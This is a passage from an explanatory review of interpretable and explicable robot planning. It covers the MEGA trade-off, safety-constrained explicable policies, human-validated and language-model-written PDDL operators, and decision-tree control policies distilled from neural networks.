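The real test problems were larger, and the rover sometimes had to explain six differences to justify its optimal plan. Chakraborti and colleagues found the same pattern with a robot bartender that could do with one hand what onlookers thought needed two. At low values of α, the robot put down its glass or shaker more often than necessary, and at higher values it worked faster but had more to explain.

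### Plan costs in search and rescue

The researchers also ran MEGA on a Fetch robot that explores a damaged building for a commander outside. The commander's map predates the disaster, so it doesn't show that rubble has blocked some corridors and collapsed walls have opened new ways through. In one demonstration, the commander expects the robot to use a corridor that is now blocked. The robot can go through a new opening, which requires three corrections to the map, or clear rubble from another corridor, which takes more effort but requires only one correction. It has to explain something even when α is zero, because the route the commander expects no longer exists.

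The paper reports average costs for three kinds of plan in a simulated version of this task. The last three columns show the results of applying the MEGA objective to those averages.

| Plan | Differences explained | Plan cost | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.50 | 2.50 | **2.50** |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 1.30 | **1.90** | 2.80 |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 6.30 |

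Compared with the optimal plans, the explicable plans had almost three times the plan cost, and the balanced plans had about 55% more. On these averages, a balanced plan has a total of 1 + 3α, which is lower than the explicable plan's 10.5α if α is above about 0.13, and lower than the optimal plan's 2.5 if α is below 0.5. Explaining one difference removes 7.5 of the 10.5 units of extra plan cost, and explaining another 1.5 removes the remaining 3.

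The range from 0.13 to 0.5 is only an illustration, because the averages come from different sets of cases, with 124 for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced ones and 40 for the explicable ones. Some of the difference in cost may come from the maps rather than the type of plan. The figures would also differ in other buildings, since the loss depends on how much the expected route differs from the best one.

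### Did people accept the plans they expected?

The cases came from a game in which 27 people played the commander. Each saw 12 maps with a marked route and judged whether the route was the best possible. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Players could choose to lose 5 points for an explanation, which showed them corrections to their map. They were also warned they would lose 400 points for accepting a route the robot couldn't follow, although the game contained none.

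People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was explicable, and therefore already the best on the player's old map. They asked considerably more often about balanced plans and plans optimal for the robot, both of which look wrong on that map, and they asked about the two kinds at about the same rate. A balanced plan makes the explanation shorter but doesn't seem to make people less likely to want one.

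*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) still assumes that behaviour which fits people's expectations should need no explanation. The game casts doubt on this, but its rules encouraged people to ask for explanations. Changing a wrong answer into a right one was worth 70 points, so asking was worthwhile if an explanation raised the chance of being right by more than about seven percentage points. The players also knew that their maps might be out of date, so even when a route was clearly the best on the map, they had good reason to check for a new opening. Chakraborti and colleagues themselves attribute the requests to the incentive to be cautious and the effort of working out which route is best.

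The figure of a third also rests on only 40 cases, and the paper's counts are hard to reconcile. It lists a total of 447 cases, but 27 people with 12 maps each would give 324. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) describe the study more fully in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper. They report that most people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Some people asked very often and others much less, so the researchers suggest that a robot learn a separate α for each person.

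### Computing time

MEGA also takes much more computing than ordinary planning, because each model it examines is a separate planning problem. There are four possible sets of corrections when the planner's and observer's models differ in two ways, 128 when they differ in seven, and 1,024 when they differ in ten. The table gives the time in seconds for the rover and bartender problems.

| Problem | 2 differences | 7 differences | 10 differences |
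|---|---|---|---|
| Rover 1 | 1 | 6 | 144 |
| Rover 2 | 2 | 126 | 1,062 |
| Rover 3 | 8 | 10 | 53 |
| Bartender 1 | 19 | 164 | 5,576 |
| Bartender 2 | 2 | 58 | 953 |
| Bartender 3 | 45 | 4,184 | 5,062 |

The slowest search took more than an hour and a half. Searches that end with a short explanation are usually faster. For the first and third rover problems with ten differences, three corrections were enough, so the search had at most 176 models to examine. The other four needed six corrections, so the search had up to 848 models to examine. The planner needs to search only once per problem, because changing α changes the totals but not the models.

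### When the expected behaviour is unsafe

In MEGA, α penalizes extra plan cost but doesn't limit it. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives an example in which this could be dangerous. A robot has to hand someone a box, and the person expects it to put the box down nearby, next to a cup. The person can't see whether the cup is full of water. If it is, the robot may knock it over and cause an electric shock. A planner that gives too much weight to the person's expectations would put the box there anyway.

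Hanni and colleagues use a constraint instead. They work with policies and measure performance by return, which is the total reward an agent can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Their method looks for the policy with the highest return in *H*, subject to

return in *R* ≥ δ × highest possible return in *R*,

where δ (delta) is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. If δ is 0.9, the agent may give up at most 10% of its return to meet expectations. The limit applies from every state, so a good start can't make up for a bad continuation.

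The method first removes any action that would break the limit even if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. An exact search then starts from the best policy in *R*, changes one action at a time and abandons a branch once it breaks the limit. It may return several policies, because different policies may suit the observer better from different states. A faster, greedy search returns only one. In a grid of 4 by 5 squares with δ at 0.85, the exact search took 164 minutes and the greedy search took less than a second.

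Hanni and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on a robot:

- **Cliff:** The agent can safely walk along the edge of a cliff, but the observer thinks it might slip and expects it to stay far away. The method chose routes that kept some distance from the edge, but less than the observer expected.
- **Cave:** The agent earns 30 points for each of two coins and 100 for leaving the cave, and loses 100 if a monster catches it. The observer overestimates the danger and expects it to take one coin and leave. With δ at 0.9, the agent took both coins by a longer route that kept it further from the monster.
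- **Dining table:** A user expects a robot to put a napkin beside their plate, but a vase of water is in the way. The robot's best policy was to leave the napkin by the vase. With δ at 0.85, it drove round to reach the plate safely, and with δ at 0.8 it moved the vase first.

In the cave, for example, one coin and the exit are worth 130 points, ignoring discounting and the risk of capture. That is 81% of the 160 points for both coins and the exit, so the expected behaviour falls below a limit of 90%. The observer was too cautious in both simulations, so the simulations tested whether the method avoids wasteful behaviour. Only the dining table test involved an unsafe expectation.

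The limit protects people only if every unsafe policy has a much lower return, which Hanni and colleagues assume. Suppose a spill subtracts 100 points but happens only once in 100 attempts, and the best possible return is 50. A policy with this risk would lose an average of one point, or 2%, so it would pass even with δ at 0.95.

### Separate limits for safety and performance

Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, therefore limit safety and performance separately. Their agent learns by reinforcement learning to maximise a score for meeting the user's expectations, subject to

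task return ≥ *d*₀ and safety cost ≤ *d*₁.

The designer sets the limits *d*₀ and *d*₁ in the units of the task, which is easier than choosing a weight to balance quantities on different scales. Training changes the policy in small steps that should keep it within both limits. If a step breaks a limit anyway, training uses the next step to bring the policy back within it.

In one simulation, the agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The user didn't know about the hazards but thought that some boxes were fragile. An agent trained only for the task pushed a box out of its way. Agents trained to meet the user's expectations, either alone or in a weighted sum with the task, avoided the boxes but entered the hazardous areas. The new method avoided both the boxes and the hazardous areas and still reached the goal efficiently.

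Another simulation tested the limit on performance. The user expected the agent to press two buttons before going to the goal, and the agent lost reward for moving away from the goal. Without the limit, it pressed both buttons and did poorly at the task. It pressed only the nearer button when the limit was applied, partly meeting the user's expectations, as MEGA's balanced plans do.

The researchers also had a robot arm pass cups to a user. The user expected the cups to be placed close by, but a glass was in the way. The policy that followed only the user's expectations knocked over a plastic bottle used in place of the glass. With both limits, the robot gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup near the user.

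These limits hold only on average. An average safety cost of 2.5, the limit in the button test, could come from a cost of 25 in one attempt out of ten and zero in the other nine. The two limits may also conflict, which makes the search fail. In that case, the researchers suggest relaxing the performance limit. Forbidding operators that no person has validated is stricter, because it applies to every plan.

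### What if the planner misjudges the observer?

MEGA and *Safe Explicable Planning* both assume that the planner knows what the observer believes. If the planner is wrong, it may accept a lower-quality plan that surprises the observer anyway. This is less of a problem when a robot only has to travel between two places, since people generally expect a short path. Expectations vary much more in tasks with many kinds of action. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people, because users would find it cumbersome to describe everything they believe. Its method uses a language model to predict from a user's question where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's model. This helps the robot give an explanation, but it can't help the robot choose an expected plan before the user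 asks a question.

A planner can also learn expectations from examples. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, asked people to label plans and trained a model to predict the labels from how far each plan was from the expected one. The planner then used these predictions to search for more explicable plans. *Explicability?*, which shares several authors with that paper, warns that people may have labelled plans by what they wanted the robot to do instead of what they expected it to do. It also questions whether a model learned from a crowd would fit an individual. The 2025 policy search uses a learned score of this kind, but in its experiments the researchers specified the user's expectations themselves.

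Most of this work also assumes that observers can tell which plan is optimal. The search-and-rescue players had trouble with this even on small maps, and for some tasks computers can't do it reliably either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers systems that combine separate steps with continuously changing quantities, such as a battery's charge. It notes that optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case, and questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan at all. A more realistic standard might be that a person can't see an obviously better alternative.

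People's expectations also change as they watch a robot. If a commander thinks a corridor is blocked and then sees the robot drive through it, the commander can infer, without an explanation, that it is clear. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) therefore presents a planning method for an observer whose model changes during the task. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks, although legible and predictable behaviour will still help them coordinate with it.

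Repeating a task favours explanation, because the robot has to make a correction only once if the observer remembers it, while an expected plan adds extra plan cost every time. If the rescue robot repeated the same task ten times, that extra cost would count ten times. On the average figures, the optimal plan with a full explanation would then have the lowest total whenever α was above 0.05, compared with 0.5 for a single run.

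## What happens when a planner may use only operators that people have validated?

Hanni and colleagues limit the average safety cost. A designer can instead have people check every operator once, before any planning, and let the planner combine only the ones they approve. An observer may still find a plan strange, but someone has read and approved each action in it.

### Why fewer operators can't give a cheaper best plan

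Let *O* be all the operators in a planning model and *V* the ones that people have validated. Any plan that uses only operators from *V* is also a plan in *O*. If the starting state, the goal and the costs stay the same, then

lowest plan cost with *V* ≥ lowest plan cost with *O*.

The same reasoning applies to interpretable classes of prediction models, except that an interpretable model always gives some prediction, while a planner without the right operators may find no plan.

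Suppose a robot has to take three parcels from A to B with a cart that holds one parcel. The validated operators load one parcel, drive the cart and unload one parcel. There are also two unvalidated operators, one that straps all three parcels to the outside of the cart and one that takes them off. Every action counts equally, so a plan with fewer actions is better.

| Operators the planner may use | Best plan | Cost |
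|---|---|---|
| Validated only | Three deliveries and two return trips | 11 |
| Validated, plus strapping on | The same | 11 |
| Validated, plus strapping on and taking off | Strap on, drive, take off | 3 |
| Validated only, but a locked door needs an unvalidated operator | None | – |

Validating only the operator for strapping parcels on would gain nothing, because the planner would have no way to take them off. An expert with little time should therefore validate operators that work together. The loss also grows with the number of parcels, since ten would take 39 actions with the validated operators.

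A penalty would be more flexible than a constraint. If each use of an unvalidated operator added 3 to the plan's cost, the strapped plan would cost 9 and the planner would choose it. If each use added more than 4, the planner would deliver the parcels one at a time. But no finite penalty would stop the planner from using an unvalidated operator on the locked door, because it has no other plan.

The inequality compares the best plans in a fixed model, so it may not hold in practice. A planner that stops at the first plan it finds may find a better one when it has fewer operators to search through. The shorter plan may also fail in the real world. Suppose that, if the straps give way, clearing up and delivering the parcels one at a time takes as long as 40 actions. If this happens with probability *p*, the strapped plan takes as long as 3 + 40*p* actions on average, which is less than the 11-action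 plan only if the straps fail less than 20% of the time.

### What validation has to cover

Many planners read operators written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. An operator can be wrong in several ways:

| What to check | Example of a mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A bracket is missing | The planner can't read the file |
| Preconditions | Driving to B doesn't require an open door | The robot stops at a locked door |
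| Preconditions | Loading requires an empty room for no reason | The planner overlooks good plans |
| Effects | Unloading doesn't make the cart empty | The planner thinks the cart is full for ever |
| The real skill | The gripper drops heavy parcels | The plan fails although the operator looks right |

A planner guarantees only that its plan works in its planning model. If the model leaves out a door's lock, a valid plan can send a robot to a locked door. People can find some mistakes by reading an operator, but they have to test the robot's gripper to find out whether it drops heavy parcels.

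Programs can do part of the checking. In *Generating consistent PDDL domains with Large Language Models*, Smirnov, Joublin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write planning models and sent inconsistencies back to it with suggested repairs. The most common error, 37% of the total, was using an object of the wrong type. A planner then tested whether any plan reached the goal. In four of five runs on Tyreworld, a standard test domain about changing a tyre, none did. Smirnov and colleagues warn that passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct model. They also report that people could correct a generated model in minutes, while writing one from scratch takes hours.

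Errors of meaning are harder to find automatically. In a preliminary experiment for *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether planning models contained such errors. It was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

People have less to read if one operator stands for several smaller steps. For example, "log in" can replace entering a username and then a password. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, explain that such a replacement is sound if every sequence of actions that is possible in the shorter model can be carried out in smaller steps that achieve the same result. GPT-4o made almost no errors when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room, but more when it had to merge actions. Someone who approves "log in" therefore also needs evidence about the steps it replaces.

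### A language model writes and people correct

Writing operators by hand takes expertise. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, divided the work between a language model, people and an ordinary planner:

1. GPT-4 reads a plain-language description of the robot's surroundings and of one action, and writes the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. When it introduces a new kind of fact, such as whether an appliance is on, it also explains that fact in plain language.
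2. The program repeats this for every action and then goes through them all again. In the first pass, GPT-4 may not realise that a cupboard can be closed until it reaches the action for opening one.
3. A program called VAL reports syntax errors. GPT-4 translates the operators into plain language, and people describe any factual errors in ordinary sentences. For example, they might point out that the robot can't pick up a potato after mashing it.
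4. GPT-4 corrects the PDDL, and a planner called Fast Downward uses the corrected operators for every later task.

The researchers tested this in May 2023 on three domains with 41 operators in total. The third column counts the parameters and individual facts in the corrected operators.

| Domain | Operators | Parameters and facts | GPT-4 errors | GPT-3.5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 | At least 218 |
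| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 | 38 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 | At least 94 |

Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors. The other 56 were factual, such as letting the robot pick up an object without checking that nothing was stacked on it. GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages but introduced two new errors. GPT-3.5 could not correct them all.

Guan and colleagues then compared three ways of planning on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks:

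| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan and revises it after feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward plans with the corrected operators | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 was much better at describing actions than at putting them in order. Even with up to eight rounds of feedback, it often repeated the same faulty plan. Correcting an operator also saves people from having to point out the same mistake in every later plan.

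Fast Downward failed only when GPT-4 had mistranslated the goal into PDDL, an error that checking the operators can't prevent. Newer models still occasionally mistranslate goals. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six language models on goals that video game testers had written informally. Each model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best reached 96%.

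Graduate students who knew PDDL found the errors in Guan and colleagues' study. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 could act on good corrections, but not that ordinary users would notice the errors. It also assumes that the robot knows the starting state perfectly, and its success rates count plans that are valid in the corrected model, not tasks that a robot completed.

Some of the valid plans were also odd. Fast Downward sometimes had the robot put a knife it wasn't using on top of a toaster, which rarely happened in GPT-4's own plans. GPT-4 also followed step-ordering instructions that the PDDL model could not express.

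### Leaving out the human corrections

More recent systems try to write correct operators without human help. The survey *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) covers about 80 works on language models that write planning models. It warns that current methods for writing operators produce only one version, which may leave out constraints people had in mind. Some projects still rely on manual repair. In *SPAR* (2025), which generates planning models for flying robots, researchers fixed by hand any errors that remained after a set number of automatic attempts.

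*PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in removing people from the process. A language model writes a planning model, runs a planner on it and revises its work in up to 50 steps. A second language model checks the resulting plan for breaches of common sense, such as moving a ring that lies under another ring. The researchers then ran the final plans in simulated environments that the system had not used while writing the planning model. The table shows the outcomes for 106 problems, all with the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash.

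| Method | Invalid syntax | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the second model | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier system | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 |
| The language model plans directly | – | – | 27 | 79 |

PDDLCoder solved 90% of the problems. In nine of its 11 failures, the planner found a plan that was valid in the generated model but didn't work in the test environment. Without the second model, this happened 28 times. Checking only that the planner finds a plan would therefore miss most of PDDLCoder's failures.

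Direct planning solved 75% of the problems, a much higher share than GPT-4 solved of Guan and colleagues' tasks in 2023, and it beat the earlier system that wrote operators. The case for a separate planner is therefore less clear than it was, at least for small problems. Step-by-step planning by the language model failed on every problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved the largest one. But PDDLCoder generated more than four times as much text per problem and needs a capable language model. It solved no problems with Llama 4 Scout.

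Language models may do better on familiar test domains than on a company's own warehouse. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) still uses ten well-known domains from planning competitions. However, PDDLCoder solved 93% of the problems in a domain that its developers invented for the test, so familiarity doesn't explain all of its success.

Nobody has validated the operators that PDDLCoder writes. A designer who wants a planner to use only validated operators could treat these as drafts for people to check. The drafts now contain fewer errors, but a reviewer who rarely finds an error may read less carefully.

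### Operators learned from a robot's experience

A robot can also learn operators by trying out its skills. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) starts with a robot that has skills such as stacking but no description of when they work. The robot tries sequences of skills and records images before and after each one. If stacking succeeds once and fails once, but the current operators predict success both times, the program shows both cases to GPT-5 and asks it to name a fact that distinguishes them, such as whether the lower object is already covered. The program keeps the fact if it helps explain the attempts so far. To write an operator, the program groups successful attempts that changed the same facts and uses the facts that were true before all of them as preconditions.

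Yang and colleagues call a set of operators sound if its plans correctly predict what will happen, and complete if it can produce a plan for everything the skills can do. Removing unvalidated operators can't make a sound set unsound, but it can make a complete set incomplete. Yang and colleagues prove that once the program has resolved every conflict of this kind, the operators agree with all the attempts it has observed, though they may still be wrong about situations the robot hasn't tried.

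They tested the method in a simulated kitchen on 20 easy problems, 20 hard ones and ten impossible ones:

| Source of the plan | Easy, solved | Hard, solved | Impossible, recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Operators learned by SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Operators learned from random attempts | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| A model that reads images and picks each action | 46% | 14% | 20% |

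The learned operators did much better than a model that chose actions directly, but worse than the expert's operators on hard problems. A high score in the last column doesn't necessarily mean the operators are good, because a planner that can do almost nothing also recognises every impossible problem. The success rates count problems solved within several attempts. With SkillWrapper's operators, the robot tried an average of 6.3 plans per hard problem, so many plans that were valid in the model failed when the robot carried them out.

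People can read SkillWrapper's operators because GPT-5 gives each fact a name. But GPT-5 also labels each fact true or false from an image, so a sensible name can mislead if GPT-5 labels the fact true where a person would not. Concept names in bottleneck models can mislead in the same way. Yang and colleagues call the operators human-interpretable, but their experiments measured planning, not whether people understand the operators.

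In other systems, people have to supply the names themselves. Keller, Tanneberg and Peters (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning*, learn operators from demonstrations by maximising

number of distinct stages in the demonstrations − α × number of operators.

The penalty α favours a small set of general operators. A constraint rules out operators that allow a shorter plan than the one demonstrated, since a shorter plan would suggest a missing precondition. The researchers named each learned fact by overlaying images of scenes in which it was true, which let them read the operators. In three simulated tasks, these operators still worked with new goals and more objects. A neural network that chose the next skill directly failed in both cases.

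*Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues, 2026) uses operators whose facts are only zeros and ones from inside a neural network, so nobody could validate them by reading them. The results still show how much a planner can lose when it has only a limited set of operators. With these operators, a planner succeeded on 62% of goals that the researchers had created with one random action and 22% of those created with five actions. Allowing each operator several possible outcomes raised these figures to 72% and 29%.

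The full system first tests each plan with a second network, which predicts where the blocks will end up. If no plan passes, it searches through predicted positions without using operators. It solved about 60% of the five-action problems, roughly twice as many as the better planner that used only operators. The operator-only planners failed mostly because operators were missing, as with the locked door. When the operators were sufficient, planning with them was about 155 times as fast as searching through positions.

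### Comparison with end-to-end policies

An end-to-end policy maps observations to movements without using operators. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares such policies with BISON, a system that is given its operators in advance. BISON learns readable rules for choosing the next operator, and a small neural network then moves the robot arm.

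Across eight simulated environments, BISON succeeded 79% of the time, while two versions of an end-to-end model that works from images and text solved nothing. This comparison favours BISON, which received processed information about the objects instead of images. Neural networks with the same kind of input are a fairer comparison. All of these systems trained on problems with three objects, and the networks often did worse than BISON on problems with more than six.

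The operators seem to help most when a task has more steps or objects than the training examples, but they don't guarantee that the robot can carry out each step. BISON's failures often occurred when the neural network had to perform an operator in a situation unlike its training data. A person could read and approve every operator without discovering this problem.

### Have users validated operators?

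Few studies have asked users to check operators, and those are small. *Planning in the Wild* (2015) had eight people who were new to PDDL look for errors in planning files, to test software tools for the task. More recent research may not show people the operators. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), participants saw plans in plain language, some with explanations.

People without much programming experience can learn to describe actions to a robot by their preconditions and effects, as ten did for *iRoPro* (2021). In *End-User Programming of Low- and High-Level Actions for Robotic Task Planning* (2021), 20 of 21 participants completed all the tasks, in 41 minutes on average. At first they confused preconditions with goals, and only 35% said they had no difficulties.

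*A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (Liang, Pellier and colleagues, 2018) reports the most direct test of validation. Eleven people, most with little or no programming experience, taught a robot to move a red block from one zone to another. They then reviewed the operator the system had derived from the demonstration. Its precondition was that the red block was in the first zone, and its effect was that the red block was in the second. The operator had two faults: it applied only to red blocks, and it didn't require the second zone to be empty.

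All 11 people approved the operator, and none noticed either of its two faults when the researchers asked for improvements. With so few people tested, as many as a quarter of users could still notice such faults. After watching the robot fail with a blue block and then with an occupied zone, everyone saw what was missing.

Almost half of the participants expected the robot to account for the occupied zone, although the operator didn't mention it. They seem to have filled the gap with their own common sense, which makes a missing precondition easy to overlook when reading an operator. Most also had trouble putting the condition into the required form, suggesting "don't put the block there if the zone is occupied" instead of "the zone is empty". Liang and colleagues recommend letting users choose from a list of conditions.

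A designer could have the planner try each operator in unfamiliar situations and show people the results before they approve it. This would probably catch more missing preconditions than only reading the operator, but people would still have to think of the right situations to test.

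## How well do decision trees and short programs perform as control policies?

Many robots and game-playing systems follow a policy rather than planning, and the policy is usually a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A designer who wants a policy that people can read in full can use a decision tree or a short program instead.

Some of these policies are very simple. In a standard test called mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024), Marton, Grams and colleagues trained a tree whose main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already rolling. The tree scored 94 points and a neural network scored 95. On a spacecraft landing task, a tree trained with the same method scored −57, while the network scored 241.

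### Imitating a neural network

Reinforcement learning improves a network by adjusting its weights in small steps. This works badly for a tree, because changing its first test can send every state to a different leaf. So researchers usually train a network first and then fit a tree to its actions.

The simplest way to train a tree to imitate the network is to record the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fit the tree to these records. But the tree will sometimes make a mistake that the network would not, and reach a state that the records don't cover. Recordings of a careful driver, for example, don't show how to steer back from the verge. An algorithm called DAgger solves this problem by letting the tree act and recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.

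Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built on DAgger with an algorithm called VIPER, which gives more weight to states where a wrong action is costly:

weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − lowest *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows the network from then on. *V*(*s*) is the total reward to expect if it follows the network straight away. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action. VIPER works as follows:

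1. The network plays several games, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program draws a training set from the records, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
3. CART, the greedy algorithm from 1984, fits a tree to this training set.
4. The tree plays the next games. The program asks the network what it would have done in each state and adds the answers to the records.
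5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 many times and keeps the best tree.

Suppose that in the video game Pong, the worst action would lower the expected score by only 0.1 when the ball is far from the paddle, but by 2 when the ball is about to pass it. VIPER would sample the second state 20 times as often as the first, so a tree with few leaves would use more of them for states where a bad action would lower the score a lot.

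Bastani and colleagues use an example to show why counting how often a policy disagrees with the network it copies isn't enough to judge it. An agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The largest reward is behind a door near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and through the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at the door but earns nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward.

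In Pong, weighting the states made the trees much smaller:

| Pong score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

In cart-pole, where a moving cart must keep a pole upright, a tree with a single question got a perfect score. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a tree needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Nobody could understand a tree that large, but the main aim of the work was to produce policies that a computer could verify.

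### Training the tree directly

A small tree that imitates a network may waste leaves on states it never reaches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) gives an example in which an agent must cross a slippery 12-by-12 grid without falling into holes. The network often passes through the right side of the grid, and VIPER's tree used leaves to copy its actions there. The tree never reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

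Vos and Verwer instead search for the tree that earns the most reward. They write the task as an optimisation problem whose variables include how often the agent takes each action in each state. Constraints require the actions to come from a single tree with at most eight leaves. Given enough time, the solver can prove that no better tree exists within this limit. The table shows some results after two hours of solving, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1.

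| Task | VIPER | Direct search |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slippery grid, 12 by 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Exclusive or | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

In eight of the 13 tasks, the directly trained trees were close to the best policy of any size. VIPER's poor result on exclusive or may be due more to CART than to imitation, since greedy algorithms have trouble with such patterns, as in the two-drug example. The solver needed more time on tic-tac-toe, which had the most states (2,424). Unlike VIPER, direct search also needs a complete description of how the environment behaves. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) made direct search about ten times as fast by improving the tree in rounds, but its method still has to list every state.

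A robot's joints can take infinitely many positions, so nobody can list its states. Marton and colleagues found a way to train trees for such tasks with ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy always acts as a normal tree with yes-or-no questions. Only when the program calculates how to adjust the tree does it treat each question as if the answer changed smoothly. They compared the results with trees of depth eight that had learned by imitation:

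| Task | Direct training | Imitation | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −80 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −854 | −191 |
| Lunar lander | −57 | −150 | 241 |

Higher scores are better. The directly trained trees averaged about 50 nodes across all the test environments, compared with 292 for the imitating trees. Direct training clearly improved scores on the last two tasks, but the trees still scored lower than the network.

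### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, compared many kinds of small policy. They took existing neural experts for eight classic control problems, four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and four Atari games. For each expert, they fitted 15 kinds of imitator:

- one linear policy, which calculates weighted sums of the inputs
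- decision trees in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes
- oblique trees in the same five sizes, whose questions can combine several inputs, such as whether position plus twice the speed is above 3
- neural networks in four sizes, from 2×2 to 16×16.

Repeated runs produced about 40,000 policies. To measure interpretability without human participants, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each policy as plain Python that performs one operation at a time. They then measured the time the code took to choose an action, as a proxy for the work of simulating one decision, and its size in bytes, as a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. Without the rewriting, large and small policies of the same kind got nearly the same values.

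The two measures ranked the policies differently, as Lipton's comparison of deep trees with compact networks would suggest. Trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure depends on whether a person would understand the inputs.

The small policies almost always matched the experts on the classic control problems, but on average they fell short on the MuJoCo robots and Atari games. Some fairly simple policies passed the threshold for solving Pong and HalfCheetah, but none did for Seaquest. No kind of policy was best on every task. A small network best balanced score and simplicity on the lunar lander, and a tree did so on Pong, which the more complex imitators failed to solve.

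A policy that counts as having "solved" a task can still score far below a neural policy. The threshold for solving HalfCheetah was 3,000 points, and a neural policy for the same robot scored almost three times that in a 2026 study of pruning.

### Pruning a large tree

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) started with decision trees of up to 1,024 leaves that imitated another policy, then pruned them. The table shows average scores before pruning.

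| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| Pendulum | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar lander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walking robot) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

With enough leaves, a tree can evidently land the spacecraft well. It did better than its teacher, which was much weaker than the network Marton and colleagues trained. Trees controlling the two walking and running robots lost about half of the score, even with 1,024 leaves.

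Ringer and Tokic tried three ways of pruning decision trees. The first limits the depth of the tree. The second removes a question when nearly all the training states that reach it call for the same action. The third, which did best on most tasks, runs the policy and counts how often it uses each node. It then removes a batch of the least-used nodes and runs the policy again. If the average reward has fallen too far, it restores the batch, splits it in half and tries removing each half separately.

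On most tasks, the trees could lose many leaves before the score fell sharply. The cart-pole tree went from eight leaves to six with no drop in score. The pattern was less regular for a version of the lunar lander with continuous thrust, where the score fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 137 with 121, then rose to 206 with 32. The score of 206 is above the usual threshold of 200, but it may be partly due to luck, because the trees with 31 and 33 leaves scored 168 and 194, and results varied widely between attempts.

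Pruning branches by visit count is also risky in safety-critical work, because a branch for a rare emergency gets few visits. If no emergency happens during the test runs, removing that branch won't lower the average reward.

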